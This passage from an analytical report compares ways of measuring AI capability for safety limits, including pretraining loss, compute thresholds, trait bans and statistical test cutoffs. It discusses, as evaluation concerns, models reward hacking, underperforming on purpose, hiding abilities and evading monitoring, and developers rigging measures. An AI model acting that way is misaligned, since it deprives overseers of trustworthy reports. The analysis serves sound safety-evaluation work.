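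A developer could also manipulate the loss more crudely, by mixing 10 per cent random noise into a model's predictions so that each correct token gets about nine tenths of its former probability. The loss rises by $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105, so a model at 0.76 would measure 0.865, not far from GPT-4.5. The developer could restore the model at any time by removing the noise. Ivanov gives an even simpler case in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, however capable it is otherwise. An inspector with access to the model would spot both tricks, but might not be able to tell whether a company had moved its code for honest reasons.

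The third objection is that companies barred from improving pretraining beyond some point will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan writes "may be a more dangerous path." A model that learns from rewards can learn to satisfy the program or person assigning them instead of doing the intended task, and more training gives it more opportunities to learn this. An invoice agent rewarded for emptying its queue might learn to approve doubtful invoices. Lorica adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. The loss might then fall very quickly when the limit loosened.

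The first and third objections are strong against a limit on loss alone but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. Fear of a shift to reinforcement learning is also a reason to limit that stage, if anyone can find a way to measure it. So the two men disagree less about whether to use loss than about how much to rely on it. Both work for companies that any limit would restrict.

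Kaplan proposes using several measures instead. oaoage lists overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is closest to his main concern, recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight. All three cover the finished model. But they also have the elicitation problems that loss avoids, since a model may evade monitoring in ways that testers never tried. A company could also understate its speed-up by keeping poor records of how its researchers use AI.

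### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

A limit that companies can work around may still slow them down. Ivanov tried to estimate by how much, using 19 reasoning models with published weights and 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the perplexity of each raw model and fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's score on the Epoch index from that perplexity and the release date.

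At a fixed perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so

$$\frac{6.9}{13.3} \approx 0.52.$$

About half of the progress would therefore have continued without any improvement in perplexity. The 95 per cent interval runs from 35 to 75 per cent. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov points out that this might even be the right amount of slowing.

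He is cautious about whether it carries over. The data leave out the leading closed models and one large open model that didn't fit on his machine. The formula accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, but a close fit to past models doesn't show what companies would do under a limit. Companies improved pretraining and later training together in those 18 months. With pretraining capped, they would move people and computing to whatever remained, so progress at fixed perplexity could be faster than 6.9 points a year. It could also be slower, because some open-weight developers may have trained on the answers of stronger closed models, and under a general limit there would be fewer stronger models to learn from. The firm had a similar problem with memory and duplicate invoices, where it couldn't use comparisons between agents to predict what would happen after a change.

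Ivanov's work weakens one of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI's measurements emphasize code. Ivanov measured perplexity on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all from after every model's training data ended. The three perplexities correlated strongly, and the estimate hardly changed with the choice of mixture. Code therefore seems to be an acceptable test text for open-weight models.

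### Comparing figures from different companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan warned readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

Different ways of dividing text into tokens are enough to cause the problem. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, so the negative log probabilities sum to 90 for each model. If one model's tokenizer divides the page into 100 tokens and the other's into 90, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the sum by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind.

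The choice of text is harder to correct for. Mowshowitz thinks the figures needn't be comparable at first, because the path from one model to the next in the same family matters most. A company could then promise that its loss would fall no more than 0.1 below today's level. But suppose half of one company's test code is boilerplate that every model predicts almost perfectly. An improvement that lowers the loss on the other half by 0.1 lowers the average by only 0.05, so under the same promise this company could improve its model twice as much as a rival whose test code contains no boilerplate. The slopes of the two curves aren't strictly comparable either. A change of unit doesn't affect METR's ratio of seven, though, because the ratio compares OpenAI only with itself.

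A shared text would solve most of this, but it can't stay secret for long once several companies have it. Outside evaluators could instead bring new text to each company, run the raw model themselves and measure its loss per character. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay includes outside checks, while Kaplan proposes evaluators embedded in the companies. This would make the figures comparable and expose crude manipulation such as added noise, but it wouldn't address reinforcement learning.

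### Computing thresholds and lists of traits

Existing laws and proposals use other triggers, which have different weaknesses:

| Trigger | Same meaning in every company | Known before training ends | Includes gains after pretraining | A way to stay under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Only on shared text | Yes | No | Improve the model in later training |
| Anthropic's index | If one tester runs every model | No | Yes | Underperform on the tests |
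| Training compute | Nearly | Yes | Partly | Use more efficient methods |
| List of traits | Only if the law specifies the tests | No | Yes | Avoid bringing out the trait |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above $10^{25}$ operations, and its developer then has extra duties, such as providing technical documentation. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, gives a common rule of thumb: multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and the result by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is

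$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{25},$$

which is above the European threshold.

Compute is more comparable across companies than any other trigger discussed here, because an operation is the same everywhere. But its meaning is much less stable, because developers learn to do more with the same amount. Some researchers have proposed $10^{26}$ operations as the mark of a sufficiently dangerous model. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that. A rule at $10^{26}$ would therefore have missed most of a leading developer's models that year, without any attempt at evasion. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. When a better method produces a stronger raw model from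 the same compute, the loss falls but the compute figure does not change.

Osogami mainly objects that training compute also misses what agents gain by computing for longer on each task. A limit on that computing would be hard to define, because an agent can store the results of one run for use in another, and several people can run copies of the same agent in parallel. He would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human. Regulators would allow sequences of $T$ actions only once they knew that sequences of up to $T-1$ had very low risk. Inspectors could count actions in the same way for every developer. But the number of actions is a poor guide to harm, since an agent that handles invoices needs only two actions to read a supplier's bank details and email them to a stranger.

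The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 and not yet law, takes the most direct approach by outlawing superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. This lets lawmakers name the abilities they fear, and a developer can't escape the ban by moving progress from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But a trait is usually a matter of degree. If a law forbade systems that can deceive their operators, one company might test for a single successful lie and another for a deception that lasted a month. Both could claim to comply unless the law also specified the test, the success rate and the amount of elicitation.

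The level at which a trait counts as present also determines what the ban covers. In November, an article in the American magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Supporters of a pause might welcome that, but a court would still need to know which of today's systems had the traits. A developer that wanted to stay within the law would have an incentive not to test for them, so a trait-based ban needs testing by someone else.

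## Where the requirements conflict

A compute threshold is easier to compare across companies than a ban on listed traits, but it misses more of what makes a model capable. Many of the other requirements conflict similarly, so improving a measure in one respect often makes it worse in another. Some of these conflicts follow from logic, so no discovery will remove them. Others are statistical, and testers can ease them by running more trials. The rest come from the limits of present methods.

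### Generality against computability

Universal intelligence covers every task a computer could set, but it is logically impossible for any program to calculate all the weights it gives them. A designer could make the weights calculable by limiting how long the programs that describe the tasks can run. But the limit would favour some tasks over others, as the choice of reference machine already does.

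A finite set of tasks avoids the logical problem but creates a statistical one. Burden points out that the number of samples needed for a given coverage rises exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. If invoices vary in three respects, such as language, length and legibility, and each has five possible values, there are 125 kinds of invoice. With ten respects there are nearly 9.8 million, and running an agent once on each kind would cost about $18 million at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $1.84 a run.

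Testers can skip most of these runs if they assume that an agent that handles a hard case can also handle easier ones. Burden imagines a chess program that breaks this assumption by beating the world champion but losing to an amateur. The more an agent behaves like that program, the less a sample of its results supports any general claim.

### Many dimensions against a clear verdict

Logic alone explains why capability profiles leave some pairs of agents unranked, which rarely matters for a safety decision. False alarms matter more, and they are a statistical problem. If an agent is within its limits on ten independent dimensions, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

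$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

Testers could bring this back to 5 per cent by demanding stronger evidence on each dimension, so that each test raises a false alarm only 0.5 per cent of the time, but the tests would then miss more real dangers. If an agent's level on one dimension is three standard errors higher than a harmless agent's (a standard error is the typical size of the random error in a measurement), the original test would miss it 9 per cent of the time and the stricter one 33 per cent. To bring the miss rate back to 9 per cent, testers would need about 70 per cent more trials on every dimension.

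A solution that requires less testing is to keep the original tests and repeat only those that raise an alarm, using new tasks. If an agent fails only when both the original test and the repeat raise an alarm, the overall false-alarm rate is about 2.5 per cent, and the tests miss the dangerous agent 17 per cent of the time.

Without such adjustments, adding dimensions makes more harmless agents fail but does not make the verdict less safe. An agent that breaks one limit still has to get past the test for that limit, however many other tests it passes.

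### How far below the limit to stop

A developer tests a model for hacking ability on a scale from 0 to 100, with a limit of 70 and a standard error of 4. If it approved every model that scored below 70, a model exactly at the limit would pass half the time. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the developer has to stop at

$$70 - 1.645 \times 4 \approx 63.4.$$

The 6.6-point safety margin makes some harmless models fail. A model whose true level is 65, for example, would fail about 65 per cent of the time. With four times as many trials, the standard error would fall to 2, the cutoff would rise to 66.7, and the same model would fail only 20 per cent of the time.

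The 5 per cent is a convention, and a developer can replace it with a figure based on the costs of the two mistakes. Let $W$ be the cost of wrongly passing a model and $S$ the cost of wrongly stopping one. Passing has the lower expected cost when

$$P(\text{level} > 70 \mid \text{score}) < \frac{S}{W + S}.$$

If the developer knew nothing about the model before the test, and the errors follow a bell curve, the cutoffs are:

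| Cost of a wrongful pass, relative to a wrongful stop | Highest passing score |
|---|---|
| Equal | 70 |
| 19 times | 63.4 |
| 99 times | 60.7 |
| 999 times | 57.6 |
| 1 million times | 51.0 |

The usual 5 per cent is therefore right only if a wrongful pass is 19 times as bad as a wrongful stop. For a model that might help someone attack a power grid, the ratio is surely much higher. In the last row, multiplying the ratio by more than 50,000 only triples the margin. That is reassuring only if the bell curve is accurate almost five standard errors from its centre, and nobody has evidence that it is.

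The standard error also doesn't account for any ability that testers failed to elicit. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), an industry body's report on how leading developers test their models, recommends leaving a margin for better elicitation techniques and treating results as valid only for a limited time. If the developer expects new prompting methods to add 5 points within a year, the cutoff of 63.4 should drop to 58.4.

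### Reliable upper limits against cost

Part of this conflict is statistical. If an agent fails every trial, halving the upper limit on its success rate takes twice as many trials. The harder part comes from current testing methods, because testers can't be certain that nobody will find a better prompt, and the best models now solve many of the hardest tasks.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved, such as the open questions in FrontierMath. No model can have memorised the answers, so the test is also harder to game. But a model's failure to solve an open problem in mathematics is weak evidence that it can't hack a company.

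Whether a better measurement is worth its price depends mostly on how close the score is to the cutoff. Suppose a wrongful pass costs $95 million and a wrongful stop costs $5 million, which gives the ratio of 19. A model that scores 63 has a 4 per cent chance of being over the limit, so passing it has an expected cost of $3.8 million, which is the most a perfect test could save. A further test with a standard error of 2 would save about $3.1 million on average, so the developer should buy it if it costs less than that.

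At a score of 58, even a perfect test would be worth only about $130,000, and at 50, less than $30. Its value would also fall at scores well above the limit. At 75, the developer should stop the model, and the test would be worth about $530,000 because it might show that stopping was a mistake.

Developers already follow roughly this pattern. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if a model seems close to a threshold. They may also test more models in depth than seems necessary, because missing a harmful ability is worse than running an extra test.

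### Public tests against resistance to gaming

Other researchers can find faults in a public test, but developers can also train on its answers. A secret test is harder to train for, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs it. This conflict comes mostly from current methods and institutions.

Both companies in the dispute over loss use private material. OpenAI measures loss on its own code. According to a summary page on Epoch AI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Rivals can't train on these tests if they stay secret, but the company that owns them can still choose tests that suit it.

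An independent tester could publish its method in advance, draw new tasks for each model and release them after the results are in. Critics could then examine every task, and no developer could have practised on them. But the tester would have to keep paying for new tasks, and a model could still fail on purpose.

### Detail about components against verification by outsiders

The invoice firm can restrict its agent's memory, tools and computing time separately and check each limit itself. But a rival developer or a foreign regulator can't easily check that a company has restricted how its model plans. They can verify a single figure such as pretraining loss more easily, but it doesn't show which part of the agent to restrict.

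This conflict also comes from present methods. It is already mild for permissions, because Hyland and colleagues want agents to have typed interfaces and audit trails, which an inspector could read without understanding the model. Limits on goals or internal representations are much harder to inspect. Better tools for examining a model's internals could help, but companies would still have commercial reasons to refuse access.

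### Six measures compared

| Requirement | Universal intelligence | Epoch index | Time horizon | Demand-based profiles | Pretraining loss | Hypergraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | Partly: exact for a given reference machine | Partly: exact formula, but arbitrary zero and unit | Partly: human times depend on the people tested | Partly: a language model judges the demands | Yes, for a given text and tokenizer | Yes: explicit sets and rules |
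| Several dimensions | No: one sum | No: one number for each model | No: one length of task | Yes: 18 scales | No: one average | Partly: many items, each only present or absent |
| Predictive validity | Unknown: nobody can calculate it | Good on benchmarks, weaker for specialised models | Good on tidy software tasks, poor on real work | Good on new questions, weaker on new benchmarks | Good for raw models, poor for finished ones | Untested: someone may have left out a rule |
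| Upper limits | No: no test comes close to the definition | No: scores depend on elicitation | No: the best models solve too many of the tasks | No: too few questions defeat strong models | No: later training adds ability at the same loss | Partly: covers only known routes to harm |
| Link to components | No: ignores how the agent works | No: scores the whole system | No: times the whole agent | Partly: identifies a weak ability, not its source | No: scores the whole raw model | Yes, for tools and permissions |
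| Combining agents | No: treats a group as one agent | No: a group needs new scores | No: a group needs new runs | No: lacks a rule for adding profiles | No: two losses don't combine | Yes: pools the agents' tools |
| Affordability | No: incomputable | Yes: reuses published results | No: skilled people must do long tasks | Fairly: software rates the questions | Yes: no answers to grade | Yes, once someone has written the rules |
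| Resistance to gaming | Weak: the choice of machine can favour an agent | Partly: many benchmarks are harder to game than one | Weak: a model can fail on purpose | Weak: developers can train on the questions | Weak: noise or later training gets round it | Partly: inspectors can check tools, but not unknown routes |

The hypergraph is the only one of the six with a rule for combining agents, but it can't show how good an agent is at anything. None of the six provides a full upper limit. Universal intelligence is the least practical, although its definition is the most general.

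### Choosing for the invoice agent

The firm controls the agent's permissions and can list them completely, so it should start with the hypergraph. It can then block unsafe combinations, such as reading bank details and sending email. Next, it should run a trial with those combinations blocked, using its own invoices and fraudulent emails. It can do without comparability and generality, because no other company relies on the result and the agent does only one job.

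The margins should differ between actions. Hyland and colleagues list eleven task characteristics from earlier research, including how critical a task is, how easily someone can verify the result, and how far its effects can be undone. A clerk can delete a wrong payment from the queue in seconds, so the firm can tolerate some of those errors. The firm can't recall bank details once they reach a stranger's inbox, so it should use software to block such emails rather than rely on a low score in a fraud test.

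A demand-based profile would help the firm decide which invoices to send to the clerk. The Epoch index and the time horizon might help the firm choose a vendor, but they can't show which permission to remove.

### Choosing for a frontier model

A developer deciding whether to release its strongest model can't list everything millions of users might connect to it. The developer needs evidence about what the model can do in several dangerous fields. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment, which developers can run in order of cost.

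A relative assessment compares the new model with one the developer has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks, for example, it probably adds no biological risk. Demand-based profiles and separate indices for each field would suit this comparison, because an overall average could hide an unusual strength in biology. Developers can also measure perplexity on specialised scientific text during training, before ordinary benchmarks give useful results.

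If the comparison is inconclusive, a bottleneck assessment tests whether the model has an ability that attackers lack, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work. A threat simulation goes further by having beginners work through the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it. The difference in success between the two groups is an estimate of how much the model helps.

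The strongest model most needs testing, but it often has no equally capable predecessor that the developer has judged safe, so the inexpensive comparison is least useful for it. Bottleneck tests also usually examine one model at a time, while an attacker might combine a model that has good ideas with another that carries them out well. The developer should therefore put predictive validity and strong elicitation ahead of low cost, and set wider margins when a wrongful release could do more harm.

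### Choosing for a limit shared by developers

Companies that agree to a shared limit have to trust each other's pauses, so they need a figure they can all check, even if it leaves out much of what matters. A company can pause on its own without such a figure. For example, Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about self-improvement.

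Loss is suitable as a one-way trigger. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss sets a minimum for a model's capability but no maximum. If a model's loss falls below the agreed value, the companies have reason to think it is at least as capable as they feared, but a loss above that value doesn't show that the model is safe. Outside evaluators would have to measure the loss of both raw and finished models.

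The companies would give up detail about components and most of the dimensions and still face evasion. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some support to Kaplan's worry about a shift to reinforcement learning. It reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

*People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay by Altman and Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". A loss of 0.70 can't express such a limit because it has no human reference point. The time horizon has one, but it becomes harder to use once models outperform the people whose completion times it relies on.

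### Whether a set of measures escapes the conflicts

If no single measure is good enough, the obvious answer is to use several, as Kaplan proposes. A set really can reduce statistical errors. Imagine four measures whose errors are independent. Each raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of safe models and misses 20 per cent of dangerous ones. The results depend on how many alarms it takes to stop a model:

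| Alarms needed to stop a model | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Dangerous models missed if the developer has rigged two measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 19% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Any two | 1.4% | 2.7% | 36% |
| All four | 0.0006% | 59% | 100% |

Stopping a model only when at least two measures raise an alarm misses fewer dangerous models and stops fewer safe ones than relying on a single measure. But if a developer has made sure that two of the measures never raise an alarm, this rule misses more than a third of dangerous models. Stopping a model when any one measure raises an alarm misses far fewer in that case, but it stops nearly a fifth of safe models, so the choice of rule again depends on how bad each kind of error is.

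The measures may also fail together. Kaplan's other three measures all concern the finished model, so a model that hid its abilities could lower its scores on all of them. Adding more tests with the same weakness would then help very little.

Existing measures have already disagreed about which models advance the frontier. Faisal describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies should wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. Judged by loss, GPT-4.5 advanced OpenAI's frontier and o3 didn't, but Anthropic's index gives the opposite result. A company free to choose between the two measures after seeing the results could have exempted either model.

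The companies would therefore have to agree on a rule before testing, and they could give each measure its own consequence instead of counting how many raise an alarm. The rule might require outside tests of the finished model if its loss was low, and might block release if there was evidence that the model could evade monitoring, whatever the other measures showed. The companies could then no longer pick a favourable result, but whoever wrote the rule would still have to decide how many safe models they were willing to stop to catch a dangerous one.
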